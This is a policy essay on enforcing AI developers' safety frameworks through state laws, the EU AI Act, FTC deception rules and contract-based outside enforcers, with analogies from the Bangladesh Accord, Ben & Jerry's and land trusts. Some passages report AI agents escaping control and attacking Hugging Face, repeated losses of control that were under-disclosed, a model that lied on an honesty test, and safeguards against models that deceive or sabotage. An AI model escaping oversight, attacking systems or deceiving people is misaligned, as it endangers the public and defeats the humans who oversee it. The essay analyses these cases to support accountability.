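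Much now depends on the nonprofit, whose financial interests have changed. If a risky release raised the company's value by 5%, the nonprofit's $130 billion stake would gain about $6.5 billion. Its warrant rewards rapid growth even more. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The directors must ignore stockholders' profits when they decide on safety, but the nonprofit can spend its own gains on charity, so the directors could sincerely believe that a profitable release served the mission.

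Bonta and Jennings can sue if the directors neglect their duties, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a cyberattack by its AI agents. But the attorneys general had more bargaining power before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed them not to object. To stop a later change, they would have to convince a judge, possibly within 21 days.

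## Laws that make a company's own safety framework enforceable

Two attorneys general had power over OpenAI under charity law because it began as a nonprofit. Its main competitors did not begin as nonprofits, so an official who wants to hold them to their safety policies needs another legal basis. A legislature can provide one by letting companies write their own safety frameworks but requiring them to follow what they publish, and by naming an official who may sue if they don't.

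### California, New York and Illinois

The framework rules in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. They apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using a model inside the company (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.12*, 2025). The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

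The company must then comply with its framework. The law sets no minimum strictness for the thresholds or safeguards, so a company with a weak policy can satisfy the law by describing the policy honestly and following it.

Several other duties help outsiders detect a breach. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also regularly send a state emergency office a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

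Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The public gets no right to sue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the legislature has already cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state attorney general can seek these penalties, but private citizens cannot sue, as Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act* noted of the earlier version. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce some provisions, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, and can write rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI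 Models*.

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can see records that the public can't, which should make it harder for a company to break its framework unnoticed.

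### How a company may change its framework

Under California's amendment rule, a company must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The rule does not require anyone outside the company to approve the change, and it sets no standard for an adequate justification. The law also does not define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. New York's lawmakers brought their Act into line with California's, so developers there should face much the same procedure. The new office might use its rulemaking power to define a material change, but that would not give it the power to refuse one.

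California's SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after changing its framework to publish its reasons, whereas OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general requires 21 days' notice before certain changes to its governance. A wait before a change takes effect can eliminate what the company would gain from it, as the 30-day procedure did in the earlier example. Under SB 53, a developer could weaken its framework on June 1, release a model on June 2, and publish its reasons by July 1. It would have to publish the summary of its risk assessments by the day of the release, so it could not easily hide what it had done. A change that affects only internal use could stay hidden for longer.

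Companies also have some choice over which document the law covers. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's detailed commitments are voluntary while its legally binding ones are vague. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy, which was not the document it had written for the statute.

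The voluntary document still has some legal weight because SB 53 also prohibits developers from making false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. Anthropic would risk breaking the law if it told the public that it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy when it knew that it hadn't.

### The European Union's wider powers

The EU's AI Act relies less on what a company chooses to promise. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health and safety. Developers still have that duty if they delete a safeguard from their own frameworks.

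Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million.

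Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, among other ways. Signatories write a safety framework and send it and any update to the European Commission within five business days of adopting them. The public learns less than it does in California because the Act sends information mainly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

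| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard | The company | The company | The Act sets a general duty, and the company proposes how to meet it |
| Who enforces it | The attorney general | The attorney general and a state office | The European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
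| Private right to sue under the law | No | No | No |
| Can an official refuse a change? | No | The Act gives no express power to refuse | No, but the Commission can require safeguards or restrict the model |

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace the state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. In November 2025 a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The next month President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he cannot repeal state laws by order. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

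OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) suggests a national system that would build on the state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the idea as "reverse federalism", because Congress would adopt rules that the states had already written. Companies would have one set of rules to follow. But if Congress also took enforcement away from the states, whether companies were held to their safety frameworks would depend on a single federal agency's willingness to sue.

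### The older rule against deception

Long before SB 53, American officials had a way to act on some broken promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, can sue companies over deceptive practices. Under a policy statement the agency issued in 1983, it must show three things:

1. A statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead consumers.
2. The consumers were interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
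3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a customer lost money. Only the FTC can enforce this statute, though many states let customers sue under their own consumer laws.

The FTC applied the rule to privacy policies, which many companies had published voluntarily. One case involved Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses and had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, and it later revised its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that the first rentals were deceptive and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information customers had provided under the old one. Gateway settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

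By that reasoning, Gateway could change its promise to future customers but not to those who had already relied on it. The principle is harder to apply to AI safety because, if a developer weakens the tests for its next model, its customers have usually not handed over anything that the old promise still protects. The FTC would also have to show that promises about catastrophic risk affect which chatbot people choose. That is plausible for some business customers but less so for most users.

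A deception case can nevertheless make a promise harder to change. The FTC often settles such cases with a 20-year order that the company cannot change by itself. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC allegations that it had violated the order. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so much of its power over Facebook came from the order.

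### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, links to "High" cybersecurity ability. Those safeguards are meant to protect against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and treated it as its first at the High level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, the model's safety report, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

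OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safety report had clarified the meaning. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on indirect tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

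OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its interpretation with the model. But the interpretation was convenient, and OpenAI could have revised the framework before the release, as Calvin pointed out. SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements might protect what OpenAI told the public about its compliance. The exception does not apply to the separate duty to follow the framework, so a court would have to decide what the framework required.

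That can happen only if the attorney general sues. His office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the release appears to have followed.

Other companies have interpreted their frameworks in similar ways. Gallagher recounts that in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, saying that the rule did not apply to a coding model. If companies can usually find a favourable reading afterwards, an enforcer needs a framework with precise conditions, but the company decides how precise they are.

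In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. This time it relied partly on the Frontier Governance Framework, a separate document that OpenAI had published in May to meet its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear arms, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the safety reports for OpenAI's next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, gave no tiers.

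OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had published assessments under that policy, but the Midas Project objected that they did not cover loss of control. This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can see that the tiers are missing. OpenAI may have assigned them privately, but the statute requires a company to summarize the assessments it makes under its framework and their results, so keeping all the tiers private would be hard to justify.

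### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI and its controlling nonprofit over a July cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The case rests mainly on laws older than SB 53. The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones, so the state could use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. Relying on the older laws makes sense because they let a judge order a company to change its conduct, while SB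 53 provides for financial penalties.

OpenAI's promises are central to the deception claim. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments, under strict control and constant oversight. He argues that it instead missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and failed to follow its internal policies. The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

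In the nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and he wants a court to make the company remove that danger. If he is right, OpenAI would be liable even if it had never published a safety policy, and it could not avoid liability by rewriting its framework.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. This response could help OpenAI argue that its precautions matched those of its competitors, but it does less to answer the claim that its assurances were misleading when it made them.

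The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as well as the profits from the alleged violations. The penalties would depend on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties if the court treated 80 incidents as one violation each, but $2.5 billion if it counted one misleading statement to each of a million users. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

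### What enforcing a changeable promise achieves

SB 53 lets the state attorney general enforce a company's safety framework, but the company remains free to change it. Attorneys general should be harder to buy off than investors because they own no shares that would rise with a risky release. But the company doesn't need to buy them off, because it can change the framework without their consent. The law therefore adds no one's losses to the left-hand side of the earlier survival condition, only the cost of drafting a new version and explaining it publicly.

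The penalties are also small, with a maximum of $1 million for one violation. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year in early 2026, so $1 million was less than half an hour's sales. If a company breaks its framework for a release worth $30 million and pays the maximum for one violation, it is still $29 million ahead. If it rewrites the framework first, it pays no penalty.

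The laws make it riskier for a company to break its safety policy quietly, although "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," as Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini. A company that discovers an awkward test result must hold back the model or change its policy and explain why. If it does neither, it risks a suit for ignoring the policy or misrepresenting what it did. If it changes the policy publicly, customers, employees and legislators can react.

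That freedom has a drawback, because a company that must obey its framework has a reason to put less in it. Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that this is already happening, and Gallagher doubts that audits would help much, since an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed rules designed to be easy to follow. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because AI is changing too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards. He may well be right about the standards, but a legislature could leave the technical details to companies and still require them to announce a weaker framework a month before using it.

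## Outside enforcers created by contract in other industries

The state laws on safety frameworks let an official punish a company for breaking its framework, but nobody outside the company can block a change to it. A contract can give an outsider the right both to enforce a promise and to block changes to it. Clothing brands have given such a right to trade unions, and many landowners have given one to conservation charities. Unilever gave a narrower one to the directors of an ice cream maker it bought. In each case, someone later tried to escape the promise.

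### Clothing brands and the Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Western brands had mostly relied on their own inspections and on codes of conduct like Wal-Mart's, which foreign workers failed to enforce in court. Unions and campaigners had already proposed a binding agreement. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a garment workers' advocacy group, Gap contributed to the text but refused to sign, and announced in October 2012 that it would keep monitoring factories itself. After the collapse, 40 brands and retailers signed a five-year agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. The number of brands had risen to 220 by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

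The unions were parties to the contract, so they did not have to prove that anyone had meant to benefit them. Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), a dispute went through these stages:

1. A union or brand took its complaint to a steering committee, on which unions and companies had equal numbers and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair.
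2. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote.
3. Either side could appeal to binding arbitration, a private hearing whose result both had to accept.
4. If the loser did not comply, the winner could enforce the result in the courts of the loser's home country.

The unions also had good information, because the safety inspector who ran the inspections did not work for the brands, the unions or the factories, and had to publish each report within six weeks. Brands had to make their suppliers fix the hazards, ensure that the suppliers could afford the repairs, and stop buying from any that refused. The brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much they produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.

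By October 2014 the inspectors had visited about 1,100 factories and found more than 80,000 hazards. Five years later the factories had fixed about 90% of the problems found in the first inspections, though only 254 had fixed all of theirs, according to the encyclopedia article *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. Some of this work would probably have happened anyway, because the government and a rival group of brands, including Gap and Walmart, were running their own safety programmes. But the rival group's members had made weaker commitments to pay for repairs.

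The unions used their right to arbitration twice, bringing cases against two brands in July and October 2016. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers fix hazards in time or ensured that the suppliers had the money to do so. In September 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the claims could proceed, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018). Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018, one in December and the other in January.

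The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, or roughly $13,000 per factory. It also paid $300,000 into a fund that supports the two federations' work on pay and conditions, according to IndustriALL. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* reports that the law firm Covington & Burling represented the unions without charge. The right to sue is less useful to an enforcer that cannot count on free legal help.

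The settlements suggest that the brands took the threat of arbitration seriously. However, the arbitrators never decided how quickly a brand had to act, so other brands learned little about what the contract required. The arbitrators had also ordered the parties not to name the brands, so customers could not punish them. The payment to the unions' fund was small and served garment workers, but it illustrates the risk that an enforcer that settles privately could accept something for itself in return for asking less for the people it represents.

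A brand that disliked the agreement could wait for its five-year term to end instead of buying off the unions. Many brands signed a successor in 2018, but factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted the programme's foreign managers to leave. In 2020 a new council that included factory owners as well as brands and unions took over the inspections. Brands and unions signed further binding agreements in 2021 and 2023 and extended the programme to Pakistan. The repeated renewals are good evidence that brands can accept an outside enforcer, but the unions had to win the brands' consent each time.

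### The independent board of Ben & Jerry's

In 2000, the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for political campaigning that its founders wanted to continue. The merger agreement, which co-founder Ben Cohen attached to his *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), gave the subsidiary an 11-member board. Unilever appointed one director and the chief executive, who also had a seat. Seven independent directors chose their own successors, and a separate company, Meadowbrook Lane, chose the remaining two directors.

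The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for protecting the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judged that this would damage the brand's essential character. Unilever controlled finance and operations, but it could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

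The agreement also listed who could go to court over which promise:

| Promise | Outsiders who could enforce it |
|---|---|
| Rules for appointing and removing directors | Anyone who was a director just before the breach, or a nominee whom the company refused to appoint |
| Living wages, operations in Vermont and a fund for socially minded businesses | Two named individuals, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, acting together |
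| A one-time gift of at least $5 million to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation | The Foundation |
| The board's authority over the social mission and the brand | None |

Unilever had to reimburse Morgan's and Furman's reasonable legal fees, but the list did not include fees for directors who sued over their removal. If an enforcer could sue over a promise, the parties needed that enforcer's signature to change or waive it. Nobody outside the contract had that protection for the social mission. If Unilever ignored the board's authority, the natural party to bring a claim was Ben & Jerry's itself, which Unilever owned.

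In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever then arranged to sell the Israeli rights to the brand to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, and Ben & Jerry's sued in July 2022 to stop the sale (Fortune (2022)). The merger agreement stated that any breach would cause irreparable damage and that the parties were entitled to a court order, but a judge refused to block the sale that August because he found the predicted harm too speculative.

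The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to organisations the board's chair would choose, according to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). Unilever later agreed to pay a Palestinian farming group $2 million a year for at least ten years. The settlement restated the board's powers but left in place the sale to Zinger, which the board had sued over.

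The directors sued again in November 2024. They alleged that Unilever had blocked statements calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and criticising President Trump, and had pushed out a chief executive who cooperated with them. They also alleged that Unilever's general counsel offered the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, a prominent position in a nonprofit that Unilever would fund if she resigned and the directors dropped the case. Unilever denied censoring the company and said that the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. No court has ruled on the alleged offer.

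#### How the directors lost their seats

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's. Within days Magnum adopted new eligibility rules for directors, including a nine-year limit that counted time already served. The limit ended the terms of three directors, including Mittal. By late January six of the board's eight members had left, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

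Magnum says the directors had become "ineligible" and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026). The directors reply that the merger agreement sets no term limit for them and forbids removal without a majority's request, whatever Magnum calls the removal. The agreement's text partly supports them, because it defines an "ineligible director" only by reference to people who were on the board in 2000 and opposed the takeover in certain ways.

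On August 21, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. The directors had argued that the board's authority would be illusory if only Unilever or a chief executive it had appointed could sue Unilever. Castel acknowledged a tension in the agreement but found that it listed all of the board's powers and that "they do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

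The judge let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over the missed settlement payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). This result broadly follows the list in the merger agreement. The directors could not defend the social mission, which was the reason for having independent directors, but they could defend their seats because the lawyers in 2000 had given each of them that right and let them keep it after losing the seats.

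Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee and Eva Schulte (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Their backgrounds are in civil rights and social justice, so they may well press for the social mission, but Cohen argues that the company appointed them improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments gave the company the right governance under the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen was still campaigning against Magnum in December (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*).

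The company also signalled that it would replace the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had joined the suit in March. Unilever had given the Foundation over $68 million in 24 years, but the merger agreement guaranteed annual contributions for only ten years. After that, they depended on Unilever finding the Foundation's activities reasonably acceptable. In July the Foundation warned that its operations were at risk because its funding had stopped, while Magnum said it remained committed to providing funds (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

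Magnum reasonably argues that every director should be removable. It accuses Mittal of abusive and discriminatory conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal has sued for defamation, alleging a campaign to intimidate her into leaving (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, 2026). The merger agreement left the other independent directors to judge such accusations, but they might be too loyal to a colleague. Magnum was also poorly placed to judge them because the directors were suing it. A neutral arbitrator could have decided whether a director was unfit without giving either side control of the board.

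### Conservation easements

A conservation easement legally restricts how an owner may use a piece of land. The owner gives or sells the right to enforce the restriction to a government body or a land trust, a charity that protects land. Such easements cover tens of millions of acres in the United States. The owner can still live on, farm or sell the land, but the restriction binds every later owner. Most easements are permanent, partly because donors must make them permanent to get a federal tax deduction.

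The land trust normally pays for enforcement. It records the land's condition at the start, visits regularly, and often asks the donor to contribute to a fund for future costs. A small charity could still struggle to sue a rich landowner, so in 2013 land trusts set up a shared insurer, Terrafirma, which helps pay their legal costs. Many states also let the original document give a backup enforcement right to a second charity or a public agency, in case the first trust closes or is reluctant to sue.

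In 2019 a California judge ordered a couple to pay the Sonoma Land Trust nearly $600,000 for uprooting an old oak from protected land and damaging the ground around it. Most violations in a survey published in 2000 by the Land Trust Alliance, the trusts' national association, were minor, and there was roughly one for every 15 easements. The true rate may have been higher, since a trust that seldom visits a property finds few violations. Trusts commonly have more trouble with later owners, who did not choose the restriction or receive the tax deduction, than with the original donors. An AI company's promise could face the same problem when new executives take over.

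Many easements also allow some development. In a 2007 study, Adena Rissman and colleagues examined 119 easements held by The Nature Conservancy, a large conservation charity, and found that 85% allowed some residential or commercial use, new buildings or subdivision of the land. Some of this was sensible, since a farm may need a new barn. But a low violation rate means less when the restrictions are loose.

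A greater danger is that the landowner and the trust agree to weaken the easement. In 1994 the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which held the easement on Myrtle Grove, a historic estate in Maryland, agreed to let the new owner divide it into building plots, even though the National Trust had no financial stake in the development. After the donor's family and others objected, the National Trust withdrew its consent and the owner sued. Maryland's attorney general then went to court to defend the easement as a charitable gift. Under a 1998 settlement the estate stayed undivided, and the National Trust paid the owner $225,000.

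In Wyoming, Johnson County cancelled an easement on a ranch in 2002 at the request of its new owners. A local resident, Robert Hicks, sued, but the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that he had no standing. The attorney general brought a separate case, and a settlement restored the easement in 2010. The easement survived because the attorney general could sue even though the county, the original enforcer, had agreed to cancel it.

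Maine tries to remove the incentive for such deals. Under a 2007 law, a court must approve any amendment that would materially weaken an easement's protection, and the attorney general takes part in the case. If the amendment makes the land more valuable, the owner must pay the increase to the easement's holder or another body the court chooses. This reduces the owner's gain in the survival condition to about zero. But the payment could give a land trust a financial reason to agree, so the court's approval is still important.

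### Stake, information, money and protection from removal

The table compares the enforcers' positions.

| | Unions under the Accord | Independent directors of Ben & Jerry's | Land trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake in the promise | Represented workers who could die in an unsafe factory | Believed in the mission but would lose little money if it failed | Exist to protect land, and depend on donors' trust |
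| Information | Independent inspections and public reports | Seats on the board, though they alleged that managers withheld material | Regular visits and a record of the land's original condition |
| Money | Brands paid for inspections, and lawyers worked free | No promised fees for defending the mission or their seats | Their own funds and a shared insurer |
| Protection from removal | Brands could not replace them, but the contract expired | A contractual ban on removal, which Magnum says its new rules did not break | Landowners cannot replace them, and the right binds later owners |

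Three cases are too few to establish which of these protections matters most, but the unions and land trusts differ from the Ben & Jerry's directors in being organisations with their own members, staff and income. A brand or landowner could refuse to cooperate with them but could not change who ran them. The Ben & Jerry's directors held positions inside a company that Magnum owned, so Magnum could try to change the qualifications for those positions. An assessment of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should therefore consider who can change the rules on who may be a trustee, as well as who can dismiss one.

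Independent enforcers were not always strict. The National Trust gave way at Myrtle Grove although the landowner did not control it, and the unions settled in secret. An organisation that expects to deal with the same companies for decades has reasons to stay on good terms with them. This can help when a promise needs a sensible adjustment, but it can also make the enforcer too lenient.

### Why AI safety promises are harder to enforce

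A dangerous ability in an AI model is much harder to observe than a locked fire exit, which an inspector can see, or a change to a hillside, which a land trust can check against an old photograph. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, even an enforcer with full access to the model might have been unable to prove a breach, because OpenAI had no definitive way to measure autonomy. A promise to let an outsider run specified tests and publish the results would be easier to enforce than a promise to keep a model safe, although the tests could miss the real danger.

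The parties to the Accord also knew what they were trying to prevent, because factories had burned and collapsed before. They could rely on building codes that engineers already understood. AI companies may have to prevent kinds of accident that have never happened, so a precise promise could soon cover the wrong risks. A broad promise can lead to disputes over what it covers, as at Ben & Jerry's, where the two sides disagreed about whether a statement on Gaza belonged to a mission they had described in 2000.

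A judge may also hesitate to block an action before anyone has seen it cause harm. In 2022, a court refused to block the sale of a brand despite a clause that described any breach as irreparable. Claims that an untested model might cause a catastrophe could sound even more speculative.

Delay is another difficulty. The two Accord cases took about 17 and 15 months to settle, but the settlement money could still make the factories safer. OpenAI followed GPT-5.3-Codex with three more major models in about seven months, so a similar arbitration over the first would still have been under way when the company released the fourth. If a company releases a model's weights, no later ruling can recall all the copies. An AI enforcer would therefore need the power to hold up a release while a dispute is pending. Neither the unions nor the Ben & Jerry's directors had that exact power.

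The Rana Plaza collapse also made companies more willing to sign binding agreements. Gap had rejected one six months earlier, and dozens of brands accepted one within weeks of the collapse. AI companies might become equally willing after a serious accident, but the first such accident could be far larger than a factory collapse.

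## Who could be given the right to enforce AI safety commitments

The global union federations existed before the Bangladesh Accord gave them a promise to enforce, and many land trusts existed before they took on easements. No organisation is in quite the same position towards AI companies, so anyone who wants an outside enforcer has to choose an imperfect candidate or create a new body.

### Five tests for an enforcer

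A good enforcer would meet five conditions:

1. It loses something if the company breaks its promise.
2. It can detect a breach, ideally before the company releases the model.
3. It can afford to act against a much richer opponent.
4. The company cannot remove it or pay it off.
5. It has a legitimate claim to speak for the people at risk.

These conditions often conflict. A company's engineers are well placed to notice a skipped test, but the company can fire them. An outside charity is harder to intimidate but may not learn of the problem until the press reports it. An effective enforcer may also lack legitimacy. A hedge fund that had bet against a developer's shares might spend millions to prove a breach, but few people would want it to decide whether a useful medical model reached hospitals.

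### The price of an enforcer

In the running example, releasing a model that failed its safety test is worth 30 to the developer and causes an expected harm of 100. Suppose a single enforcer holds the right to stop the release, personally bears a share *s* of the harm, and may keep any payment. Waiving the right costs the enforcer 100*s*, and the developer can offer at most 30. The enforcer therefore refuses only if

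100*s* > 30, or *s* > 0.3.

Hardly anyone would bear 30% of the harm from a dangerous model. If the figures are in millions of dollars and the harm falls equally on 340 million US residents, each resident's share is about 29 cents. A resident who cared only about money would sell the right to enforce the commitment for a dollar. Most people would demand more out of conscience or fear of disgrace, but it is hard to know in advance how much more.

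Limiting what the enforcer may keep is easier than finding an enforcer with a large enough stake. An enforcer that keeps a fraction *k* of any payment refuses it when the enforcer's share of the harm, *s*, exceeds 0.3*k*. An enforcer that keeps a tenth refuses if it bears more than 3% of the harm, and one that keeps nothing refuses if it bears any.

### Ways to prevent a buy-off

A contract or statute could ban private settlements by making every waiver invalid until the parties publish it. Outsiders could then judge whether the enforcer had asked for enough, which they could not do when the unions settled with two unnamed brands under the Accord.

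Court approval is a stronger safeguard. Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the government and usually keeps between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Dismissing the case requires written consent from both the court and the attorney general, so the company can't simply pay the claimant to drop it. However, a judge can review only a case that someone has filed, and an enforcer who accepts a favour might never sue.

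That is a reason to appoint several enforcers and let each act alone. If ten enforcers each bear 4% of a total harm of 100, the developer must pay each at least 4, or 40 in total, which is more than the release is worth.

Having more enforcers also helps when they have no personal stake. If each of ten enforcers has an 80% chance of being willing to accept payment not to enforce the commitment, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept is about 11%. This calculation doesn't hold if the company chose all ten because they were friendly to it. Having ten enforcers also makes mistakes more likely. If each had an independent 5% chance of blocking a release without good reason, the chance that at least one would do so is about 40%.

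The law can also send payments to someone other than the enforcer. When citizens sue a polluter under the federal Clean Water Act, any civil penalty goes to the US Treasury, though the court can order the polluter to pay the citizens' legal fees. It matters where the money goes because an enforcer may value a donation to a cause it supports almost as much as cash. A rule against personal payments would not have prevented Nike's settlement with Kasky, which funded a labour-monitoring group.

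### Employees and business customers

A developer could promise its employees, in their employment contracts, that it will not release a model before running specified tests. Any employee could then ask an arbitrator or court to enforce the promise. Special voting stock, like Anthropic's Class E, can also give employees a say.

Employees understand the technology and often see test results first. Some care enough to give up their jobs. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

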